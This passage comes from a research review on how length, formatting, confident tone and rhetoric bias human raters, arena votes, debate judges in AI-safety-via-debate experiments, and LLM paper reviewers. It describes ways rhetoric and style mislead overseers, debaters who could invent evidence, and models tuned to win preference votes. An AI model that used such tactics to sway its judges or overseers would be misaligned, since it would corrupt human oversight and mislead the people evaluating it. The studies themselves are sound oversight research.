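Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied this in PRISM, the dataset behind the earlier example about South Africa's president. The 1,396 participants first rated how important seven qualities of AI responses, such as factuality and safety, were to them. Each participant then held a few conversations, in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt and the participant scored each response from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses from 21 models.

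Some people give high scores to everything, so the researchers compared only responses that the same person had rated for the same prompt. They also adjusted for which model wrote each response and where it appeared. The table shows how ratings changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature when the others were held constant.

| Feature of the response | Surveyed quality it was meant to measure | Change in rating (points) |
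|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpfulness and relevance | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists, headings and bold lines | None | +1.93 |
| Few defects, such as stopping mid-sentence | Good writing and coherence | +1.58 |
| Similarity to the participant's self-description | Shared values | +0.83 |
| Phrases such as "some people argue" | Multiple viewpoints | +0.65 |
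| Numbers and capitalized words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Positive sentiment | None | +0.19 |
| Praise, such as "great question" | None | +0.09 |
| Varied vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
| Warnings, such as "be careful" | Safety | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey never asked about it. But the measures of the surveyed qualities are crude. A count of numbers and capitalized words was almost unrelated to how factual participants thought a response was, so the −0.51 does not mean that they disliked facts. They tended to see longer responses as more factual, and may have used length, perhaps often correctly, as a sign of how much information a response contained.

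An automatic search of written comments found requests for shorter responses from 7% of participants and requests for longer or more detailed responses from 24%. The search missed about four in five such requests, so the true shares are probably higher.

People who asked for shorter responses gave length less weight in their other conversations. A standard deviation of length was worth 5.56 points on average, and the estimate implies that it was worth about 1.2 points less for someone who had asked for shorter responses in one of five other conversations. The association remained when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations.

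The relative importance people gave the seven qualities did not predict how much they rewarded length. Their absolute importance ratings predicted it somewhat, mainly because people who cared more about shared values rewarded length less, which the researchers had not expected. A developer who wants to know whether someone likes short answers should therefore ask about length directly.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much the weight participants gave to length varied. If that weight follows a bell curve, their figures imply that about 9% of participants would rate shorter responses higher, other things being equal. The median participant had six conversations, which is too few to identify those people reliably.

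These findings don't prove that adding words would raise a rating, because the researchers did not assign lengths at random and a longer response may answer more of the question. When participants compared two responses from the same model later in a conversation, the association with length fell to 1.84 points, but even those two responses could differ in content.

Length is also a poor measure of concision, because a concise response makes each point in few words but can make many points. To test whether raters like concision, researchers would need to compare responses with the same content, such as the same three claims in 60 words and in 120. The PRISM results count against a general preference for short responses, but raters might still choose the 60-word version.

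Even in an experiment, it is hard to change a response's length without changing anything else. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had a model write outputs of different quality, and the better output was longer in 99.3% of pairs. The study then generated new outputs longer than the best ones and asked the same raters to judge again. But it could not separate a bias toward length from a preference for quality, because the extra words may have contained useful analysis.

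The preference for longer responses is also weaker in some datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest one in a different set of human comparisons, where refusals made little difference.

PRISM is also limited to models from late 2023, whose responses had a median length of only 57 words. It is poorly suited to studying formatting, too. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that structured formatting was relevant in fewer than 30% of PRISM comparisons but more than 60% of comparisons from public comparison sites.

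### Votes on public comparison sites

On public comparison sites, visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the answer they prefer. The best known of these sites is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. The sites rank the AI models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Many now also apply style control, which estimates how features such as length affect votes and removes that effect from the ratings.

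The French government runs a site of this kind called Compar:IA. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent analyzed 137,293 French-language votes from the site in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026). Bold text was among the most stable predictors of winning. After adjusting for the other features and for which models were competing, a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning. For otherwise evenly matched answers, that means about a 53% chance of winning instead of 50%.

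Readability scores added little. Two of the three formulas had no significant association with votes, and answers with a larger share of long sentences did slightly worse. Answers with more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds of winning, but variety can come from specific technical terms as well as from good style.

Extra length seemed to matter most when answers were short. Among shorter answers, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length went with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with 6% among longer ones. This may help explain why length was so important in PRISM.

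Bold text had a smaller advantage in conversations that continued beyond the first answer, at 3% compared with 16%. People who have read more may rely less on visual emphasis. But users choose whether to continue, so these conversations may differ in other ways.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected votes on ten models that AI agents had trained, plus one from NVIDIA. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. These figures don't isolate the effect of length, because some of the worst models often gave very short answers. In one model, 21% of answers were under 150 characters, which is often too short to answer a question properly.

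The next table compares estimates that adjust for the models and the other features listed. Each figure is the change in the odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation advantage in that feature.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Huang and colleagues, first round | Huang and colleagues, second round | Compar:IA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +28% | +18% (n.s.) | +48% | +8% |
| List items | +3% | +34% | +25% | +2% (n.s.) |
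| Bold text | +2% | +25% | −1% (n.s.) | +11% |
| Headers | +2% | −1% (n.s.) | +12% (n.s.) | +7% |
| Emojis | not included | not included | not included | +3% |

*Compar:IA measures differences between answers on another scale and also adjusts for vocabulary and readability, so its figures are not directly comparable.

The estimates disagree partly because long answers also tend to have more lists and bold text. When features usually appear together, researchers can tell that voters like the combination but not which part they like. On Compar:IA, bold text had an association of 27% when researchers considered it alone, and 19% when they accounted only for the other kinds of formatting.

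### How style control changes rankings

LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, first published rankings with style control, which corrects for the length and formatting of answers. With this correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena has applied style control by default since May 2025. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another site that corrects for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

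The correction can change rankings substantially. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. In the researchers' analysis, adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and models that used a lot of formatting tended to fall. In the first round of the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the NVIDIA model scored 1,182 and the best agent-trained model scored 1,161, but with style control they were almost level at 1,094 and 1,095.

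Better models may also organize their answers better, in which case style control removes some of their real advantage. A change in rank therefore doesn't show that the original votes were mistaken. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing their rankings, before and after a correction for formatting, with seven capability benchmarks. If the correction mostly removed bias, the corrected ranking should agree better with the benchmarks. Agreement was slightly lower on all seven, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The benchmarks also don't measure much of what people want from an answer, such as a clear explanation, so this test can't show which ranking is better.

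Tone can affect rankings too. For Arena's *sentiment control*, researchers counted emojis and had a language model classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the model to insult them.

After the researchers adjusted for tone, emojis and other style features, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. The site said the Llama version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In PRISM, however, positive sentiment was barely associated with ratings, so a cheerful tone may help only with some audiences or models.

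### Confident wording and missed errors

A rater may also prefer a response because they missed its mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied whether confident or complex wording makes factual errors harder to catch. They gave five models hidden instructions to write in different styles. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain. A third was to use simple words, and a fourth was to use technical language.

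Crowdworkers, who were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table excludes refusals.

| Style the researchers asked for | Responses crowdworkers marked as containing a factual error | Responses in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| No special style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
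| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers missed most errors in every style except the cautious one. They reported errors about one-fifth as often as the researchers did in responses with no special style, and about one-eleventh as often in assertive responses. Simple wording did not clearly help them, since the ratio was about one-fifth for both simple and complex responses.

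Each style had about 300 responses, so the error rates of 4.3% and 2.2% represent only about 13 and 7 responses. The researchers themselves checked only about 60 responses per style, so the error rates they found are also uncertain. The difference between cautious and assertive responses is larger, but their content also differed.

The instructions changed the content of the models' responses as well as how confident they sounded. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model normally gave a recipe. When told to be cautious, it wrote that it did not know much about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and 24% of them were refusals, compared with 3.5% of normal responses. The experiment gives some evidence that a confident tone hides errors, but it did not compare responses with the same content.

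Cautious responses got the lowest quality scores, possibly in part because they left out content. In PRISM, refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings, while warnings such as "be careful" made almost no difference. Those warnings mostly concern safety, though, so the result does not show how raters treat answers that express uncertainty.

Raters' overall impression of a response can also affect how accurate they think it is. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a model's response to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though their claims were no less true.

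Their work does not show how raters would treat awkward English. Fewer than 1% of the ordinary responses in a first experiment had grammar or spelling mistakes. Preference data from fluent models will rarely include a sound argument in clumsy prose, which may also be why readability scores added so little on Compar:IA.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) concludes that people rely too much on overconfident models in languages other than English as well.

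### Ratings without a stable preference

All of these studies assume that a rating reflects the rater's opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it often may not. Survey researchers have long found that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that their answers can change from one occasion to the next. Raters who must score every response might do the same.

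The researchers searched PRISM for cases in which one person had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, or about 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time.

They then classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and concluded that 57% reflected no real preference and 32% reflected one the rater formed on the spot. But they based this partly on whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about, which helps explain why ratings of greetings fell into the first group. A score could also change because the participant saw different competing responses. Chen and colleagues compare responses within a conversation, so their results are less vulnerable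 to that problem.

Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of ratings, so inconsistent ratings alone do not explain the preference for length. The PRISM estimate for length is about 18 times its standard error, which is far too large to be due to chance.

Raters without a firm opinion may rely on a feature such as length instead of choosing at random. Suppose two responses are equally good, and 70% of raters have considered views that split evenly between them. The other 30% have no view. If they choose at random, the longer response wins 50% of the time. If they pick the longer response 80% of the time because of its length, it wins 59% (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8). A reward model trained on these choices would learn to favor length, even though most raters had no such preference.

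Ghafouri and colleagues also found that wording affected some ratings of how harmful a prompt was. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a similar request in different words. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The researchers note that people who passed attention checks also gave inconsistent ratings, though carelessness could explain some of the differences.

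Working conditions could also shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that prolonged stress changes which responses raters reward, and that collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove the effect. They have not yet tested these claims.

Removing inconsistent raters might improve the data, but it can also change whose views count. In the harm ratings, less consistent raters tended to judge prompts as less harmful, and excluding the least consistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

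## What debate judges do when one side argues with more rhetoric

A rater who reads one confident answer has to find its mistakes without help. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point them out, which might undo the effect of misleading wording. In the earlier museum example, an opponent could answer the false claim about Monday by saying that it is an ordinary working day, which would prompt the judge to check a calendar. The argument would then fail, even with its memorable sentence about public holidays.

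For debate to expose a false claim, the opponent has to notice the claim and have enough space to answer it. The judge then has to understand that the answer settles the question, and give up any impression the claim's memorable wording has already made. If all of that usually happens, true answers have an advantage and debaters have little reason to rely on style.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that only experiments on people could show whether honesty wins debates with human judges. AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both the debaters and the judge. They recommended questions whose right answer the experimenters know but the judge does not, with a plausible wrong answer and at least some facts the judge can check. They also warned against relying on unpractised debaters,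 because honesty might win only until dishonest debaters became more skilled.

They had already tried two informal versions. In one, two debaters argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, but each debater could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to commit to claims about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. In the other, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't correct the mistake because they never noticed it. An honest debater therefore has to know what the judge is thinking as well as what is wrong with the other side's case.

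Irving and Askell also asked whether developers should restrict debaters to styles that people are good at judging. They thought calm, factual statements might be easier to judge than emotional ones, but said the reverse was possible.

### Detective stories with added rhetoric

Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested how rhetoric affects judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, published in October 2026. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a host leaves a diamond necklace on her bed during a party. The thief is Fiona, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet, and the main innocent suspect is a colonel with large coat pockets. One AI debater accused Fiona and the other accused the colonel. Each set out some facts, made its accusation and then rebutted the other side. The judges read only the debate, not the story.

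The researchers produced ordinary versions of four debates, then had a language model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four techniques. They made two versions for each combination of debate, side and technique, which gave 64 altered debates. The table shows how far each technique moved verdicts toward the side that used it.

| Technique | What the rewritten side did | Shift in verdicts (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
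|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Added a second reason, with its own facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one fact from the opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Used legal, forensic or technical-sounding terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four combined | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

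The 369 judges each read one debate and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit. The combined effect of the four techniques was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but none had a significant effect alone. The differences between them could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that verbosity works better than jargon.

The combined figure comes from a logistic model of whether a judge chose side A:

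log-odds of choosing A = 0.448 + 0.366X

X is 1 if side A used the rhetoric, −1 if side B did and 0 if neither did. In the model, A has a 69.3% chance of winning when A used it and 52.0% when B did. Moving the rhetoric from B to A therefore raises A's chance of winning by about 17 points, twice the 8.6-point shift.

The model assumes that rhetoric helps both sides equally, but the raw results do not clearly support this. Side A won 70.8% of the verdicts on ordinary debates and 66.9% when it used rhetoric, so rhetoric brought it no visible benefit. Side B's share rose from 29.2% to 50.3% when it used rhetoric. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so chance could explain why rhetoric appeared to help only Side B. Still, the experiment is better evidence that rhetoric matters than of how much it adds to a plain argument.

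Some of the effect may also come from content. The verbose side gave an extra reason, and a judge can sensibly prefer two reasons to one. The fallacies changed the reasoning as well as the words. Jargon comes closest to changing only the wording, because the debater kept the same facts and conclusions. In the researchers' example, a discrepancy in a witness's account becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency". The estimate for jargon alone is too uncertain to rule out no effect, though it fits the earlier finding that jargon can make weak explanations more satisfying.

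The researchers also had six AI models judge each rewritten debate and kept a version only if at least one model changed its verdict toward the rhetorical side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The human judges therefore read only rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI model, and the average attempt at jargon or verbosity would probably have a smaller effect. A debater trained to win would go through a similar selection, however, so the larger effect may be more relevant to AI training.

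The experiment's most important limit is that the researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never objected to the jargon or pointed out a fallacy, even in the rebuttal. The experiment therefore shows that judges do not fully correct for rhetoric on their own, but not whether an opponent who responded to it could have helped them. It also did not test quotable sentences or awkward English.

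Accuracy differed even more by speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the difference could come from the stories rather than the order. The stories with lower accuracy were not obviously harder. On the website that published the stories, readers had voted the culprit guilty by 1,161 to 156 in one of them, compared with 1,040 to 742 for Fiona. These votes are a rough guide to how hard the debates were, because the debates used only some of each story's clues.

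Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence of the opposite effect, in which judges favored whoever spoke second. They avoided this in their own experiments by having both debaters write each round at the same time and producing every debate in both orders.

### Whether judges notice rhetoric

After judges gave their verdicts, Gefei Liu and colleagues asked them whether they had noticed biased debating, defined as style, presentation or reasoning that might influence a judge. Of those who had read an altered debate, 55% said yes, compared with 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30% correctly identified the side that used the rhetoric, and 11% identified the technique. Judges recognised verbosity most easily, with 21% naming both the side and the technique.

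Judges who correctly identified the side that used more rhetoric had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Recognising the rhetoric may have helped them resist it. But the researchers asked only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

The judges who spotted the rhetorical side were also no better at finding the culprit, with 52% answering correctly compared with 51% of the others. Half of the altered debates gave the rhetoric to the side with the right answer, so distrusting that side was as likely to mislead a judge as to help. Judges who were familiar with the technique sided with the debater who used it as often as judges who weren't.

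These results cast doubt on simply telling judges to look past style. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies training on feedback from AI models, includes "Ignore persuasive language" in its instructions for an AI judge. A human judge can follow such an instruction only if they recognise the persuasive language, and most people in the detective experiment did not. The judge would also have to ignore the language without ignoring the evidence it describes. A checklist that directs judges to the evidence might avoid both problems, but the Brown researchers only propose testing it.

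### The reasons judges gave

Two thirds of the judges in the detective experiment explained their verdicts in writing. The researchers sorted 242 of these explanations by their main reason. The most common reason was that a suspect had the opportunity to commit the crime (92), followed by physical evidence (56) and suspicious behavior (38). Only 17 judges relied mainly on the quality of the two sides' arguments.

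Judges who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Most of the difference came from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence were right slightly less often than the others, at 63% compared with 76%. These results therefore don't clearly show that judges should look for physical evidence.

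The heel marks probably explain the necklace result. They were the physical clue that pointed to the thief, so judges who cited physical evidence had often already found the right clue. Many of those who picked the colonel wrote about his pockets, which the researchers usually classified as a reason about opportunity. The same advice could do harm if the physical evidence were misleading.

Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from rhetoric. In altered debates, 69% of judges who cited physical evidence sided with the rhetorical debater, compared with 62% of all judges who gave a reason. The rate was 25% among judges who based their verdict on a contradiction in someone's account, but there were only eight of them.

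The judges' explanations seldom mentioned style. Thirteen referred to a bias and 21 to a flaw in the reasoning. In one debate, side B was the verbose side, and the judge wrote that it was more persuasive because it highlighted the colonel's baggy suit with its large pockets. It is unclear from the explanation whether the judge responded to the evidence itself or whether the extra text made the case feel stronger.

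The explanations also give little evidence of which claims judges would choose to check, because judges in this experiment could not consult the story or look anything else up. They could still compare the two accounts and search for contradictions.

### Debates that helped people find the truth

Debate improved people's accuracy in experiments by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024), by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025), and by Carro and colleagues. In the table, the number before each arrow is accuracy without any AI argument.

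| Experiment | What people judged | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Questions about stories they had not read | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about Covid-19 | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Statements about little-known science and technology | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

These experiments show that debate can help people on average, but none of them gave rhetoric to only one side, so they do not contradict the detective experiment's finding that style can sway judges' verdicts. Judges in the detective experiment were right only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and people with little idea of the answer may be easier to sway.

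In the model above, adding rhetoric to one side multiplies its odds of winning by 1.44. By a rough calculation, if only the side with the wrong answer used rhetoric, judges' accuracy would fall from 52% to about 43%. An accuracy of 88%, as in the story debates of Khan and colleagues, would fall to about 84%. This assumes that rhetoric changes the odds by the same factor in both settings, which nobody has tested.

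Khan and colleagues gave their judges a way to check some of what the debaters wrote. The debaters could see the story and quote from it, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only the marked quotations. A debater could not support an invented scene with a marked quotation, however vividly they described it. The researchers think this was essential because a debater with the wrong answer could otherwise have made up a whole alternative story, and the judge could not have found out.

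The check confirms that a quotation matches the text, but the quotation can still mislead because of what the debater left out, and the judge has to rely on the opponent to supply the missing lines. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak case from the debater with the right answer, usually because of poorly chosen quotations. In those debates, the judge often never saw the evidence that could have exposed the error.

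The same experiment also tested what happens as debaters become more persuasive. The researchers had a model write up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because the selection helped the side with the right answer more. More persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts. These results don't directly show what happens when one side uses more rhetoric, because a version could be picked for having a better quotation, and both debaters benefited from the selection.

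This suggests that debate could overcome the problem in the detective experiment if both sides learned to use jargon, because its effects might cancel out. They would not cancel out if jargon helped hide errors more than it helped present sound evidence. The detective experiment never gave both sides the same technique, so it did not test whether the effects cancel.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether people will give up a belief when a debate shows it is wrong. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims from a fact-checked dataset. Judges could question the AI debaters, who had reference sources to cite. The judges' final accuracy was 10 points higher after debate than after consultancy. The gap was 15 points for people with mainstream views, but for sceptics it was less than 5 points and not statistically significant.

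Much of debate's benefit for judges with mainstream views came from stopping them from giving up right answers. They changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates. Across both groups, only 49% of judges who started with the right answer still had it after a consultant argued for the wrong one.

However, these debates seem to have contained little emotional rhetoric. Two AI models searched them for persuasion techniques, and both detected conflicting evidence for 67% of the claims debated. They rarely found appeals to empathy, attempts to build rapport or personal stories. The results are therefore more relevant to resisting a one-sided selection of evidence than to resisting style. The judges also justified every final answer in writing, which could help show which claims they engaged with, but the main analysis concerns their accuracy and confidence.

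Carro and colleagues found an improvement in judges' accuracy without using a hidden text. Their topics included mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic, then had each person judge a more specific statement before and after a debate. The improvement was statistically significant, but the debate group started below 50%, so guessing again at random would also have tended to raise its accuracy. The consultancy group started at 51.3% and had less room to improve this way. The final accuracy of 57.6% was modestly above chance.

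A debate may also change people's beliefs about related statements that were not debated. In another version of the experiment, Carro and colleagues asked participants after the debate about a different statement on the same topic. Participants' accuracy was 58.4%, nearly the same as in the main experiment, but the confidence interval of 49% to 67% included chance.

The experiments give conflicting evidence on whether confident judges are more reliable. Carro and colleagues found that judgments made with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments. In the story debates, about two thirds of verdicts were made with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. In the detective experiment, by contrast, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Each extra point on a seven-point confidence scale was associated with 19% higher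 odds of siding with the rhetorical debater, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.048).

Carro and colleagues got their best results by combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident people, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. If rhetoric makes people both more confident and more likely to be wrong, this method would give the most weight to the people whom rhetoric had misled.

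Even a sound criticism helps only if the judge acts on it. Elasky and colleagues compared how different AI judges used a critic's comments. Debate changed what some judges checked and cut their error rate by 7.4 percentage points. It cut another judge's error rate by only 1.2 points and left 92% of its verdicts unchanged. The researchers describe the critic as just another voice for that judge to defer to. Human judges might differ in the same way, but the experiments with them did not record what they checked.

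### Word limits

A good rebuttal also has to fit within the debate's word limit. Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 150 words per round, and Carro and colleagues allowed 100. Khan and colleagues wanted judges to read the same amount in a debate as in a consultancy, where the single adviser had 300 words per round, and to stop AI judges from favoring longer arguments. Carro and colleagues wanted to keep people's attention. A strict limit would have removed most of the verbose side's advantage in the detective experiment, since that side could not have added a second reason without cutting something else.

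But word limits may favor claims that are shorter than their rebuttals. "The colonel's coat had large pockets" is six words long. A reply might take 26 words: "The host hung up his coat when he arrived, so he would have had to go back to the closet to hide anything in those pockets." A 100-word turn has room for sixteen such claims but only three such replies, which would leave 22 words for the debater's own case.

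Whether this hurts the honest side depends on how the judge decides. If one exposed error is enough to lose, as Irving and colleagues proposed, the honest debater can answer the worst claim and ignore the rest. A judge who counts unanswered points would favor the debater who made more of them. Counting is sometimes reasonable, because an accusation can rest on several independent reasons. The colonel could be guilty even if the point about his pockets failed.

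Removing the length limits would not necessarily help. Irving and Askell wanted experiments to use questions whose full argument is too long for the debate, because a debater who could write out a complete proof would hardly need to debate an opponent. Within a limit, a verified quotation can replace a long explanation with one decisive line.

Short turns might also make quotable sentences more valuable, since they make a point in few words and are easy to remember when the judge decides. Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues each used a single word limit for their main results, and their tasks were too different to compare 150 words with 100. A direct test would give human judges the same disputes under several word limits. In some disputes the false claim would be short and its rebuttal long, and in others the reverse. If tight limits favor compact claims, accuracy should fall most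 where the rebuttal needs more space than the false claim.

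## Whether AI reviewers share the bias

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a person. It can read a long paper in full without getting tired, so using one might remove presentation bias. But language models learn from human writing, and many also learn from human preferences, so they could pick up the same bias. LLM judges already review some papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) analyzed 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, and a detector had classified 21% of them as AI-generated.

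### One paper in four styles

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested two features of style separately. One was how native the English seems, and the other was how confident the wording sounds, whatever the strength of the evidence. They sampled 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in four ways. The native version had a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences than the non-native one. The confident version had fewer hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", and more boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates", than the cautious one. They told the model to keep every claim, number and citation, and to make no grammatical mistakes in any version.

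Six models then reviewed the versions one at a time, without the authors' names, and gave each an overall rating from 1 to 10. A rating of 5 or more counted as acceptance. The table shows the share of papers for which each version got the higher rating. The two versions tied on the remaining papers.

| Reviewer | Native / non-native rated higher | Ratio | Confident / cautious rated higher | Ratio | Accepted only if confident / only if cautious |
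|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% / 14% | 1.3 | 20% / 8% | 2.7 | 5.6% / 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% / 21% | 0.9 | 40% / 6% | 7.0 | 21.0% / 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% / 32% | 1.0 | 36% / 27% | 1.3 | 15.1% / 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 24% / 19% | 1.2 | 52% / 9% | 6.0 | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 19% / 17% | 1.1 | 36% / 10% | 3.7 | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 37% / 34% | 1.1 | 55% / 19% | 2.9 | 19.6% / 7.9% |

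None of the six models showed a statistically significant preference between native and non-native versions, but all six significantly preferred confident versions to cautious ones. When the researchers combined the two features in 126 of the papers, every model favored the non-native, confident version more often than the native, cautious one. That difference was significant for four models.

Some of the changed verdicts are random, because a model can rate the same text differently on different runs. Gemini's ratings varied most. For 11.1% of papers, it accepted only the native version, and for 10.9% only the non-native version. The difference between these figures is more informative than either one alone, and it shows no overall preference. Compared with cautious wording, confident wording raised the acceptance rate by 18 percentage points for Claude and 5 for Gemini. Gemma and Qwen almost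 never changed their verdicts because they rated nearly every paper well above the acceptance threshold.

Confident wording helped weaker papers about as much as stronger ones. Claude preferred the confident version of 44% of the papers ICLR had accepted and the cautious version of 6%. For rejected papers, the figures were 37% and 5%. Confident wording therefore seems to have made the models more lenient without helping them tell good papers from bad ones, though ICLR's decisions are only a rough guide to quality.

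Checking an LLM judge against people may not reveal this bias. Claude's ratings of the original papers were closer to human reviewers' ratings than the reviewers' were to each other's, yet its ratings favored confident wording the most. Using several models might not help much, since all six models' ratings favored confident wording. In Baumann and colleagues' work, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

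### Whether the models reward confidence or punish hedging

The cautious versions were much further from ordinary academic writing than the confident ones. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions had 0.8, and the cautious versions had 13.6. All six models rated the cautious versions below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions above the originals, while Claude and Gemini rated them lower. The rewriting also deleted references to appendices, which may have lowered both versions' ratings. Even so, most of the gap between confident and cautious papers seems to be a penalty for heavy hedging.

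To separate the effects of hedges and boosters, Macharla Vasu and colleagues used simple rules to add or remove these words in the rewritten papers. Three models then reviewed the edited versions. Each cell below shows how often the edit raised the rating and how often it lowered it.

| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added hedges to the confident version | 7% / 23% | 6% / 39% | 26% / 40% |
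| Removed boosters from the confident version | 14% / 15% (n.s.) | 14% / 23% | 28% / 31% (n.s.) |
| Added boosters to the cautious version | 7% / 21% | 12% / 23% | 22% / 37% |

Adding hedges lowered ratings, as expected, but so did adding boosters to cautious papers. A sentence with both "clearly" and "may" can sound contradictory, and inserting words by rule can make any sentence clumsy. Some of the penalty for added hedges could therefore come from clumsy editing. This is less of a concern for the main comparison because a language model rewrote the whole text.

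The instructions for reviewers could also have contributed to the penalty. They warned against giving the benefit of the doubt to "vague or unconvincing sections", and a model might consider hedged prose vague. But when the researchers removed that warning and tested Claude on 126 papers, it still preferred the confident versions, by 35% to 4%.

It is harder to rule out that hedging changed the content. "The method may reduce errors" is a weaker claim than "The method reduces errors", even if both describe the same experiment. In an example the researchers take from their own paper, a rewrite "should preserve the scientific content of the original paper". The confident version says it "preserves" the content, which turns a requirement into a statement of fact. On an automatic test of factual consistency with the original, with a maximum score of 1, the confident papers averaged 0.965 and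 the cautious ones 0.895. With hedges and boosters removed, the cautious papers scored 0.935, so these words account for some of the difference but perhaps not all.

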